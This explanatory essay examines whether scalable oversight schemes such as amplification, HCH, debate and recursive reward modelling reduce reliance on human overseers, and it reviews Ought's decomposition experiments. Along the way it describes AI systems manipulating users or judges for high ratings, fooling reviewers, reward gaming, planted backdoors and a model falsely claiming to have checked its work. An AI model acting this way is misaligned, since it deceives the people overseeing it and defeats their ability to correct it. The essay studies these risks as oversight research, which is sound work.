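# Does breaking tasks into small steps reduce how much we must trust human overseers?

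## The argument and the oversight schemes it defends

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving an AI system accurate feedback on work that people lack the time or skill to check as a whole. Developers train many AI systems on human judgments. A person demonstrates a task or marks the better of two answers, and training makes the preferred behaviour more likely. This works as long as the person can tell good work from bad. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks where no single person can do this, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A developer could wait to see how the economy turned out, but that would take years. If the developer instead rewards a quick stand-in such as user satisfaction, the AI may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

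Between 2016 and 2018, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere proposed several ways around this. Each relies on the judgments of a person, the overseer, who gets help from AI. Critics object that the overseer must then already be competent and trustworthy. Defenders usually answer that the overseer only has to judge small, easy pieces of the task, never the whole task.

### Splitting a question into a tree

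Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller questions whose answers together settle it. Splitting each of those again, and so on, produces a decomposition tree. A person directly answers the leaf questions, which are at the ends of the branches. Recombination means using the answers to sub-questions to answer the question above them.

Splitting a claim in two, then splitting each half in two, and so on for ten rounds produces a tree with 1,024 leaf questions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) discusses a counting problem with this structure. For example, the claim that there are 172 primes between 1 and 1,024 splits into the claims that 97 of them lie between 1 and 512 and that 75 lie between 513 and 1,024. After ten rounds, each leaf question is about a single number, such as whether 613 is prime, and a patient person can answer it by hand. Above the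 leaves are 1,023 larger questions. Someone has to split each of these, and someone has to answer it by combining the answers to its two parts, which for primes just means adding them.

Few important questions divide so cleanly into parts. Christiano and colleagues consider the choice between two designs for a public transit system. They split it into each design's usefulness, total cost and possible risks, then split cost into construction, maintenance, non-financial costs such as disruption, and how to trade present costs against later ones. The answers can't simply be added together, so somebody has to decide how much a more reliable bus is worth and which risks the city should accept.

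### What the person does in each scheme

In iterated amplification, developers train an AI to imitate a person who has help from copies of the current AI, then repeat the process with the new AI. This person, the overseer, receives a question, asks AI copies a fixed number of sub-questions one at a time, and then answers the original question. At first the AI answers at random, so it learns only what a person can answer unaided. Later the overseer mostly coordinates the copies' work. A second model learns to predict the overseer's choices and generates the training data, so the overseer handles only a sample of the questions. Each round splits questions by only one layer, so nobody writes out all 1,024 leaf questions. If the imitation were perfect, roughly ten rounds would produce an AI whose answers matched those of the whole ten-layer tree.

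HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is Paul Christiano's name for an imagined, unlimited version of amplification. A person answers a question and may pass sub-questions to copies of herself, each of whom may do the same, without end. Every copy does what the overseer does in amplification, which is to choose sub-questions, read the answers and write an answer. Nobody can build HCH, but it helps separate the worry about whether such a tree of people would give good answers from the worry about whether a trained AI would safely approximate the tree.

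Debate gives the person less to do. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument down the tree and ignore the rest. In the prime-counting example, Alice states the counts for both halves, Bob names the half he disputes, and after ten such choices they disagree about one number. The judge checks the sums along the way and tests that number, so only one of the 1,024 leaf questions reaches a person.

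*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling. A reward model learns from a user's feedback to score an AI's behaviour, and developers then train the AI to score well. When the results become too hard for the user to evaluate, AI systems from earlier rounds help. To rate an AI-written fantasy novel, for instance, the user has assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The user divides the evaluation, not the writing, among the assistants and combines their findings into an overall judgment. The user also gave the feedback that trained those assistants.

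### The objection

All of these schemes use human judgment as the standard for a good answer, so they have no higher standard for correcting errors in that judgment. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) make this objection to debate in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, arguing that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. If length or confident jargon sways people regardless of who is right, training will reward an AI for length and jargon.

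Some of the clearest statements of the objection come from people who work on these schemes. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who can follow arguments she could not have invented, and who changes her mind when shown a bias, reaches better answers than she could alone. A judge who accepts whatever confirms her views may reach worse answers, because the winning strategy is to tell her what she already believes. They guess, on intuition, that debate works above some threshold of ability and fails below it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They list "good human input" among the key assumptions and expect it to be one of the hardest to secure.

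The objection is also moral, since an overseer may be careless or self-interested, or may come under the influence of the AI she supervises. The scheme is also somewhat circular, because nobody would need it if they had an overseer whose judgment was sound on every question.

### The reply

OpenAI gave this reply when it announced amplification in *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). It said the method assumes that a person can identify clear smaller components of a piece of a task and can do very small instances of the task. To defend a network, for example, the overseer considers attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. At the smallest step, someone judges whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, which requires no view about network security as a whole.

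Christiano and colleagues add that the splitting need not be good either. It only has to help at all. If ten copies of an AI working under a person's direction do 10 percent better than one copy alone, the developers have something better to train toward, and they can go round again. Human organisations often outperform individuals in spite of office politics and conflicting interests, and copies of an AI that all train only on the problem in front of them should be easier to coordinate. (That last step takes for granted that the copies are trying to help.)

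The argument for debate requires even less of the person. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice claims that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to one inference, simple enough for the judge to check even if she does not know what the words in it mean. Because Alice has committed to where the *first* mistake is, she cannot move her objection elsewhere each time Bob answers it.

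The mathematical version of debate replaces the judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If such a judge only checks one AI's answer and supporting evidence, it can settle the problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters and a polynomial number of turns, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since real judges are not algorithms and real debaters do not play perfectly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) narrows the gap between real and perfect debaters with protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, where the original result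 allowed an exponential number.

Irving and colleagues think it unlikely that an AI could manipulate a person into something dangerous with a single short sentence. It would need many sentences, and its opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. In a talk on debate, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman stated the general hope that every answer people rely on will trace back to a context in which a human fully understood why it was correct.

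Neither of the founding papers tested any of this on people in a formal experiment. Christiano and colleagues used five puzzle tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and had a hand-written algorithm do the splitting. The AI learned the tasks from between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that algorithm, where ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. They say themselves that the result shows nothing about whether people can split real tasks. The judge in the main experiment of Irving and colleagues was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them. These are results about the machinery, and the claims about people came as argument. Written out, the argument has five premises:

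1. The task can be split into small questions whose answers settle it.
2. The splitting and the recombination do not themselves call for the trust in human judgment that the scheme was meant to avoid.
3. People answer the small questions reliably.
4. The errors that remain do not accumulate between the leaf questions and the final answer.
5. Small questions are hard to use for manipulating the person who answers them.

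If all five hold, people whom nobody would trust with the whole question can still supervise the answer to it.

### Two versions of the claim that tasks can be split

The premise that tasks can be split is called the factored cognition hypothesis. Informally, the hypothesis is that people could perform any task by repeatedly splitting it until a person can do each of the smallest pieces. The precise version is different for debate and for HCH.

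The hypothesis for an idealised form of debate is that every question has a decomposition tree for its correct answer in which the judge can verify every leaf. Being 80 percent confident in a leaf does not count as verifying it. Each statement in the tree comes with supporting statements and a further statement that these together imply it, so the opposing debater can also attack the recombination. If such a tree exists and both sides play perfectly, giving the correct answer is a winning strategy.

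For HCH, the hypothesis is that HCH returns the correct answer to every question. This is harder to satisfy because a good tree has to exist and the people in HCH have to find it. For example, a theorem may have a long proof in which a student could check each line. A debater who knows the proof can lead the judge to any line in it, but a tree of students has to discover the proof first. If something gave the students the right way to split each question, the two versions of the hypothesis would be nearly the same.

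Defenders of HCH can answer that a large enough tree might use brute force to find good ways to split a task. If each person splits their task in two, ninety-nine layers of splitting give a tree of about 10<sup>30</sup> people. Sceptics doubt that more people can replace the concepts and habits of splitting that a person builds up over years of work on a subject.

### Which premises each scheme depends on

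Amplification and HCH depend on all five premises, and the one about splitting and recombination matters more than the reply suggests. If humans did all the work in the 1,024-leaf tree, they would perform 1,024 leaf answers, 1,023 splits and 1,023 recombinations, so about two-thirds of their acts would not be answers to leaf questions. In amplification, answers from one round also become material for the next, so errors can pass from round to round. The overseer also reads text written by an AI, and partly for that reason Christiano later proposed "security amplification", which limits how much of an input any one person sees. Christiano acknowledges that splitting has drawbacks. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* quotes his proposal to "go on breaking tasks down anyway" and accept an "impoverished overseer" who has lost some of a person's ordinary abilities.

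Debate relies less on people to split tasks well, since the debaters do the splitting and each gains by exposing the other's bad splits. It still depends partly on the premise about splitting, because, as Buhl and colleagues point out, a debater might use one term in two senses in different sub-claims, and a judge who sees only the leaf questions could miss it. A single debate ends at one leaf, so mistakes cannot accumulate across 1,024 human answers, but the debaters choose the leaf. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors, which vary from one judge or occasion to the next, to average out over training. They worry about systematic errors, which most judges make on the same question and which a dishonest debater can seek out. Debate also depends more than the other schemes on the premise about manipulation, because training rewards the AI for convincing the judge. Even with a perfect judge,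 debate would remain vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

Recursive reward modelling fits the reply least well. Leike and colleagues require the split to cover every aspect of the result, because an AI may push any aspect that nobody evaluates in an arbitrary direction. They suggest having one AI propose the split while another looks for omissions. They leave open whether mistakes in one round grow in the next, and they say that reward gaming, where an AI finds behaviour that the reward model overrates, may be the approach's greatest weakness. They also expect the user's contribution to become more abstract and coarse-grained as the assistants take over the details, so that a user who starts by checking a summary ends by judging the novel. This is the most awkward point for a defence built on small questions.

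## What makes a judgment small, local and easy

Defenders of the reply describe the overseer's questions as small, simple or easy, as if these words meant the same thing. They cover at least four properties:

- A question is *short* if the person has little to read before she answers.
- It is *local* if she needs no knowledge of the rest of the task.
- It is *easy* if most people get it right.
- It is *checkable* if some procedure settles it, so that anyone who follows the procedure gets the same answer.

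Whether 613 is prime has all four, at least for a patient person. Most questions have only some of them.

| Question | Short | Local | Easy | Checkable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this 30-digit even number the sum of two primes? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Does this photograph contain a bus? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Is this sentence misleading? | yes | no | often not | no |
| Is this 400-page novel any good? | no | yes | no | no |
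| Does this 900-page manual contain the word "valve"? | no | yes | yes | yes |

Writing 100 as the sum of two primes takes a few seconds (3 + 97). The same question about a 30-digit number still fits on one line, and the procedure is the same: subtract a prime, test whether the remainder is prime, and if not, try the next prime. But hardly anyone could do this by hand. A question about all numbers at once can be harder still. It takes one line to state that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, but Harald Helfgott's proof runs to more than 500 pages, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI.

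Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is the opposite case. Nearly everyone answers correctly, but nobody has written down rules that give the answer for every photograph, including those with a toy bus or a bus on a poster. A majority vote among a hundred people is a procedure of a sort, but it measures agreement, so it can't reveal a mistake that most of them share.

The claim "The new drug halved deaths" can be true but misleading if deaths in the trial fell from two to one. The reader needs the trial's figures to notice. Attaching them makes the question local again but also longer. Splitting a task tends to make each question shorter but less local, since a smaller piece usually carries less context. Even OpenAI's example of a smallest step, judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, can require outside information, because a login at three in the morning is suspicious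 for an office clerk but routine for a night-shift nurse.

Checkable work can also be far too long for anyone to read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Garud (2026) reported in *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben* that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages. A computer has checked all of it, but the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) predicts an "arduous" journey to human understanding.

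### Is checking easier than producing?

One reason to expect leaf questions to be easy is that they often require a person to check something rather than make it. Jan Leike, first author of the recursive reward modelling proposal, argues that checking is easier in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay on OpenAI's plan to have AI do alignment research. Most computer scientists believe there are many problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but can't quickly find one. Similarly, people can tell who is winning a match without being good enough to play in it, and can compare phones without knowing how to build one.

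His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. Yet when different committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker support than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time. Committees can also agree on a wrong decision, and the UK AI Security Institute has described tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

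In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike applies the principle to code. A person may overlook a bug in a large program, but if an AI assistant names the line and an input that triggers the bug, she can check it herself. Debate relies on the same kind of check when a debater points to one step. The check can confirm that a bug exists, but not that there are no others, because the assistant may have missed one or withheld it. Leike notes that even proving a bug exists may take a complicated test case, which the person may then need a second assistant to check.

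Leike himself gives several exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature. A shopper needs expensive laboratory equipment to tell whether a dietary supplement contains what the label promises. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds cases where doing the task and checking it take about equal effort, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. In other cases he gives, checking takes longer. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take more time than writing it, and it takes years to test a diet of bison and broccoli that someone can propose in a moment.

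Preparation can make checking easier. Wei notes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good tests let a programmer check code without reading it. This helps when somebody already knows the answer or can safely run the code. Leike worries about code that an AI may have sabotaged, which nobody should run before reviewing it. Rewriting such code from scratch might be easier than finding the hidden flaw. A reviewer also has to know what kind of flaw to look for. Someone can plant a backdoor in an AI model by controlling only the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this will miss the relevant line.

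The argument from computer science also has a limit. It covers problems in the class NP, whose solutions are by definition quick to check. Outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. A defender of the argument can answer that the overseer doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. If she wants one that stops, she can send back any program she can't follow.

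I think that is a good answer to honest but confusing work.

It works less well against an AI whose training rewards it for passing review. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that rewarding proposals for looking promising to a human reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer, who won't send back a proposal if she hasn't noticed the trick in it.

Even where Leike is right that checking is easier, it can still be too hard. A person might be unable to check a proof even if checking it takes a hundredth of the effort of finding it. The reply depends on people answering the leaf questions correctly, and the relative ease of checking doesn't guarantee that.

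### Correct steps that miss the purpose

An overseer can answer every leaf question correctly and still approve work that fails. Suppose an AI reports that a network is safe and offers a thousand log lines as evidence. People check each line and rightly find nothing suspicious. If the log comes from a server the attacker never touched, their answers don't support the conclusion that the network is safe.

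Formal proofs show this gap clearly because their individual steps are so reliable. Mathematicians write them in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks each step mechanically. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explains how to interpret such checks in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post prompted partly by OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematics papers. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. (OpenAI never said otherwise.)

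Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found a related mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so the computer's check gives no assurance about the written argument. Somebody has to compare the two because the proof checker can't.

### The study of shortcut solutions

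Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied the same gap in AI answers to science problems. They count a solution as a shortcut if it reaches the right answer but, at an essential step, replaces the reasoning the problem tests with something experts would not accept as a substitute. A method that is merely unusual doesn't count. The solution must also leave the answer without independent support, for instance by showing only that a guess fits some of the conditions.

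Two of their chemistry examples look almost identical at the crucial line, where the model tries a candidate for an unknown metal salt. In the first, the model tries iron, checks all the conditions and rules out other candidates using an equation it has already derived from the data. In the second, the model recalls thallium sulphate and correctly calculates that it is 81 percent metal by mass, as the problem requires. But it never calculates the percentages for thallium carbonate (87 percent) or thallium nitrate (77 percent), so it hasn't ruled them out. A person who saw only the line with the calculation would have no reason to object, because the fault is in what the rest of the solution leaves out.

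In a more debatable example, the problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. The model estimates that they lie near 200,162, tests nearby odd numbers and multiplies candidates until one set matches. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because it replaces the number theory that the problem tests. Yet a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer. That is enough for someone who only wants the six primes. Whether the method is acceptable depends on why the person asked, and no single step contains that information.

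Ren and colleagues used a panel of AI models to look for shortcuts in solutions. The panel flagged 2.2 percent of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3 percent of those to competition problems and 37.4 percent of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. Among correct answers to the harder problems, the share flagged ranged from 8.2 to 44.1 percent depending on the model. To test the panel, experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, one expert to each. The panel missed 39 percent of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the clean solutions. The researchers therefore treat their rates as lower bounds, although false alarms could make the rates too high where shortcuts are rare.

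They also tried an AI checker that looks for wrong steps and ignores the overall strategy. They gave it 109 shortcut solutions and 117 clean ones, all with correct answers. As a shortcut detector it had a precision of about 42 percent, precision being the share of flagged solutions that really are shortcuts. It flagged 53.0 percent of the clean solutions for local slips and passed 14.7 percent of the shortcuts. (In a sample split this evenly, those rates would give a precision nearer 60 percent. They would give 42 percent if about three in ten solutions were shortcuts, which is close to the rate on the study's harder problems.)

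The AI checker flagged most of the shortcuts, finding no wrong step in about one in seven. But it also flagged more than half of the clean solutions, so its flags did little to distinguish shortcuts from clean solutions. People might do better or worse.

A procedure that can settle a question only helps if somebody carries it out. In one case from the study, a model said it had exhaustively checked that a number was prime, but the number is 23² × 1,867. The claim was short, local and checkable, yet an AI judge accepted it without doing the arithmetic. A human expert did the arithmetic and caught the error.

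### What the reply needs from leaf questions

The reply works only if leaf questions are easy and local. If people often get them wrong, splitting the task has gained little. If an answer depends on the rest of the task, the person has to guess or rely on somebody else to choose the context she sees, and that choice also takes judgment. In debate, even the worst leaf question in the tree has to be easy and local, because a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards it.

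A question's length matters less for accuracy, since people can search a long manual for one word even though it is tedious. Short questions are useful mainly because they cost less to answer and, in Christiano's security amplification, because they protect against manipulation.

Not every leaf question has to be checkable. Requiring this would rule out asking people what they value, or whether a photograph contains a bus. But without a procedure or some other independent evidence for checking answers, developers can only compare people's answers with one another, and they will miss any error that most people make. They therefore need at least a sample of checkable questions to find out whether the questions they call easy really are.

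None of the four properties ensures that the leaf questions were the right ones to ask. That depends on whoever splits the task and combines the answers, and judging whether they chose the right questions usually requires seeing the whole task.

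## Whether expert judgment can be split into explicit steps

Judgments that experts can't explain are the hardest cases for the premise that tasks can be split. An experienced doctor, for example, may correctly suspect a particular disease after a glance at a patient, yet be unable to list the signs that led her to it. To replace her with a decomposition tree, somebody has to write those signs down as questions that people without her experience can answer.

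### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought that much expert knowledge would be lost if it were split into explicit steps. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from everyday skills. A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how, and may believe a false theory about it. People recognise a friend's face at once, but their description of it would fit millions of strangers. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and recognised the man only from a film of him walking. Polanyi thinks diagnosis is similar. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the lists are useless to a student who hasn't learned to apply them at the bedside.

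Polanyi's explanation depends on two ways of being aware of something. A reader attends to a sentence's meaning and relies on the words without attending to them. If she repeats the word "table" twenty times and listens to the sound, the meaning fades. He concludes that nobody can attend wholly to a part while relying on it as a clue to the whole. If so, a doctor who judges one symptom in isolation no longer sees it as she does when she looks at the whole patient.

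Polanyi allows that motion studies, which pick out some of the movements in a skill, can be useful in training. But he thinks they always leave out the knack of coordinating those movements. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), quoted in *Resonant Thoughts* (2020), he says that the rules of an art can guide people who have practical knowledge of it but can't replace that knowledge.

Other philosophers accept only part of Polanyi's account. Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi's examples don't all share one pattern, and that his theory fits some better than others. Some philosophers also doubt that paying attention to a skill spoils it, at least for top athletes and performers. Even if Polanyi is right about experts, someone else may be able to identify the parts of their skill. Polanyi himself says that researchers may work out how cyclists balance, though the cyclists don't know.

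The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, argue in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980) that students depend less on abstract principles and more on concrete experience as they become skilled. In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004), Stuart Dreyfus notes that instruction normally begins with the teacher breaking the task into features a beginner can recognise. A driving instructor might tell a learner to change gear at a certain speed, whereas an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the road ahead without consulting any rule. On this view, a tree of explicit questions is a form of instruction for beginners, and people who follow it will perform like beginners.

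A task that experts do by intuition can sometimes still be split into explicit steps, even if no human expert uses them. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus often used chess as an example of intuition, and strong players do choose many moves without calculating. But in 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion by explicitly searching through enormous numbers of positions.

The sociologist Harry Collins, in his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, separates three reasons why knowledge goes unspoken:

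- *Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but haven't, because they keep it secret or don't realise that others lack it. In the 1970s Collins found that no laboratory he studied had built a certain kind of laser from written instructions alone. The successful ones had all had contact with people who had already built one.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge comes from how human bodies and brains work. Physicists can write equations for balancing a bicycle, and a machine can use them, but a person can't ride by solving them.
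- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living there. Riding a bicycle in traffic requires a sense of what other road users expect, which differs between cities and changes over time.

Effort can overcome the obstacle of relational knowledge. Collective knowledge is the most troublesome for oversight because it covers questions such as whether a remark is insulting or a contract term is unreasonable. People answering leaf questions have this knowledge, but they can apply it only if they see enough of the situation.

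In the 1970s and 1980s, builders of expert systems tried to extract specialists' knowledge on a large scale by interviewing them and turning their answers into if-then rules for a computer. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the field, described knowledge acquisition as the field's bottleneck. Specialists often gave rules that they then overrode when they saw a real case. The Dreyfus brothers thought this happened because experts who have to state rules fall back on the ones they learned as beginners.

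Some of these systems still worked well. MYCIN, a Stanford program with several hundred rules, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists rated 65 percent of its recommendations acceptable, while five Stanford infectious-disease specialists scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent. But a doctor had to examine the patient and type in the findings, so a person still did the part of diagnosis that Polanyi thought people learn at the bedside.

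### A translator who sees only fragments

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, turned this worry into a test case for amplification. Suppose the overseer is an expert translator who outperforms the best neural network. In the version of Christiano's scheme that limits what each person sees for safety, she never reads a whole passage. She relies largely on responding to whole sentences in context, a skill she can't state as instructions for other people. The only way Dai knew for the tree to match the neural translator was for people to do the network's arithmetic by hand. Each person would act as a "human neuron" or "human transistor" and wouldn't need to know either language.

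Christiano answered that the people could use a different method from the network's, first working out what the text means and then expressing that meaning in the other language. To find the meaning of a phrase, they would ask whether it is an idiom, which grammatical rule could have produced it, and how similar phrases are used in a database of sentences. He sketched this for an ambiguous sentence Dai had chosen, which begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still". One person goes through every way of cutting the sentence in two. Others list the plausible meanings of each half, cutting it again if necessary, and still others judge which combinations make sense.

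The sentence has 20 words and therefore 210 different runs of consecutive words, so people who reuse one another's answers have to interpret only 210 phrases. If every copy instead starts afresh and cuts down to single words, the tree contains 3<sup>19</sup> phrases to interpret, more than a billion. Christiano conceded that his sketch would find only one of the two readings Dai had in mind. The other reading is that the undisciplined children as a group tended not to sit still, and finding it would take a much deeper tree or a search of a very large database.

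Christiano's confidence came from a game in which someone names a task that seems hard to split and he proposes a split. He said it seemed very hard to get stuck. This evidence is informal, and a split that sounds sensible in conversation may fail when people try to carry it out.

Dai also objected that the method relies on linguistics, and a machine might be able to learn translation from examples but not linguistics. Christiano agreed that this was a general restriction on amplification. (The example is now dated, because language models can discuss grammar as well as translate.) Dai then asked how the tree would correct its mistakes. A programmer who speaks both languages can read a translation program's intermediate output and notice that it sounds wrong, but nobody in the tree reads enough to notice. If linguists in general misunderstand some construction, every copy makes the same mistake.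 Another participant suggested starting from a corrected translation and tracing the error back through the tree, which works if somebody who can translate supplies the correction.

Christiano's fallback was to let the system learn from outside sources, such as dictionaries and human experts. Dai replied that the tree would then contribute little beyond following literal instructions, and that developers might as well train an AI on those sources directly.

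In one sense, the premise is trivially true. A person who receives two digits, each 0 or 1, and answers 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise is acting as a logic gate, and enough of these gates can carry out any computation. Ought (2018), a non-profit that spent several years testing these ideas, reported a demonstration that needed less human work. Its engineer Derek Elkins answered questions about two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, and his answers were enough for software to evaluate all later expressions without him. So people can do anything a computer can do, in steps that are short, local, easy and checkable.

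But such a tree provides none of the safety promised in the reply, which depends on people's judgment of small questions shaping the final answer. A person comparing two digits can't tell whether the program is translating a letter or planning a burglary, and her answers are the same either way. Whoever wrote or trained the program determines what it does, just as if it ran on an ordinary computer. The premise is therefore useful only if the pieces can be small enough for people to answer reliably but large enough that their understanding of the task still affects the result.

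### What happened when people tried it

Ought tested whether such pieces exist by having people do the work, because the AI systems of the time couldn't. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the idea with a thought experiment much like HCH, in which each person has 15 minutes and 100 assistants. As of July 2018, Ought (2018) had run only informal tests in which one user did all the splitting and answering. Four experiments with separate people followed.

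| Experiment | Scale | Limit per person | What each person saw | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming in relay, 2018 | 103 programmers, 48 hours of work | 10 minutes | the whole problem and all earlier notes and code | 4 of 40 problems solved |
| Reading questions, 2018 | seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 people | usually 90 seconds | one question in the tree | a few questions solved |
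| Album reviews, 2019 | up to 22 people and 195 assignments on a single tree | 650 characters | one question and two rival answers | no reliable success |
| Film reviews, 2020 | 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments | a few hundred characters | one step of an argument | at best 69 percent correct |

The relay used puzzles from Project Euler, which require both a mathematical idea and a working program. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player alone would have taken 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The players solved one puzzle quickly by building on one another's work. Another remained unsolved after 41 people had spent a combined total of almost seven hours on it, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten-minute turn. One player recalled opening a ten-page document and spending his whole turn reading it. He made the most progress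 when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The four successes out of 40 are weak evidence about whether people could split the puzzles. The 48 hours averaged 72 minutes per problem, about what a single programmer might have needed, so even a modest overhead would leave most problems unfinished. Ought also noted that some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone. No comparison group worked solo, and Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players. Every player could also read the whole problem, so the experiment didn't fully test splitting.

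The reading sessions were closer to a real decomposition tree. The participants, from OpenAI and similar organisations, answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so the sessions usually ended before the group reached an answer. Ought thought the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It called the experiments exploratory and was reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

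In 2019 Ought switched from splitting the production of an answer to splitting its evaluation, because producing answers to interesting questions required extremely large trees of sub-questions (*What we do and why*, 2019). In the new game, a judge had to decide which of two experts was honest about a music review that she could never read in full. She could ask up to six questions, and each question went, with the experts' rival answers, to another judge who faced the same problem. These trees also grew large, and one ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions, without finishing. Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways to split questions by trying to win, but many of their tricks were specific to the game's rules and to album reviews.

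The film-review experiment produced enough data to score. Ought (2020) had one expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert, write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and support it with sub-claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge then rated a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. An argument failed if any of its steps did.

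People who saw only the claim guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, no better than chance. With arguments two layers deep, 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones were accepted under Ought's best settings. That is 69 percent correct, compared with 51 percent for rejecting every claim. But Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. Choosing settings the same way for judges who had seen no evidence gave 55 percent, and the two-layer arguments also scored 55 percent under other settings. Arguments with one layer reached 65 percent, so the experiment doesn't show that deeper arguments help.

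The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. Both of its sub-claims were accurate, since the review emphasised the film's politics and the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. Judges didn't notice that the sub-claims failed to establish the claim, and the second expert couldn't point this out, because no quotation can show what is missing from an argument. Under one setting nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases judges had overlooked missing evidence.

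Another of Ought's examples is one Polanyi might have used. A paragraph in a film review describes scene after scene in a way that makes clear the reviewer liked the film, though no single sentence says so. A few short quotations from the paragraph don't show this. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases but hadn't tried them.

Ought acknowledged flaws in the experiment, some of which made the task easier. Its own staff wrote the claims and were supposed to choose ones that two-layer arguments could support. Other flaws made the task harder, such as the rule that rebuttals had to be quotations. Across all four experiments, Ought reported no case in which people working on separate pieces of a task did something that one capable person couldn't have done faster alone. The trees were far smaller than those Christiano had in mind.

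### Wentworth's argument from ordinary work

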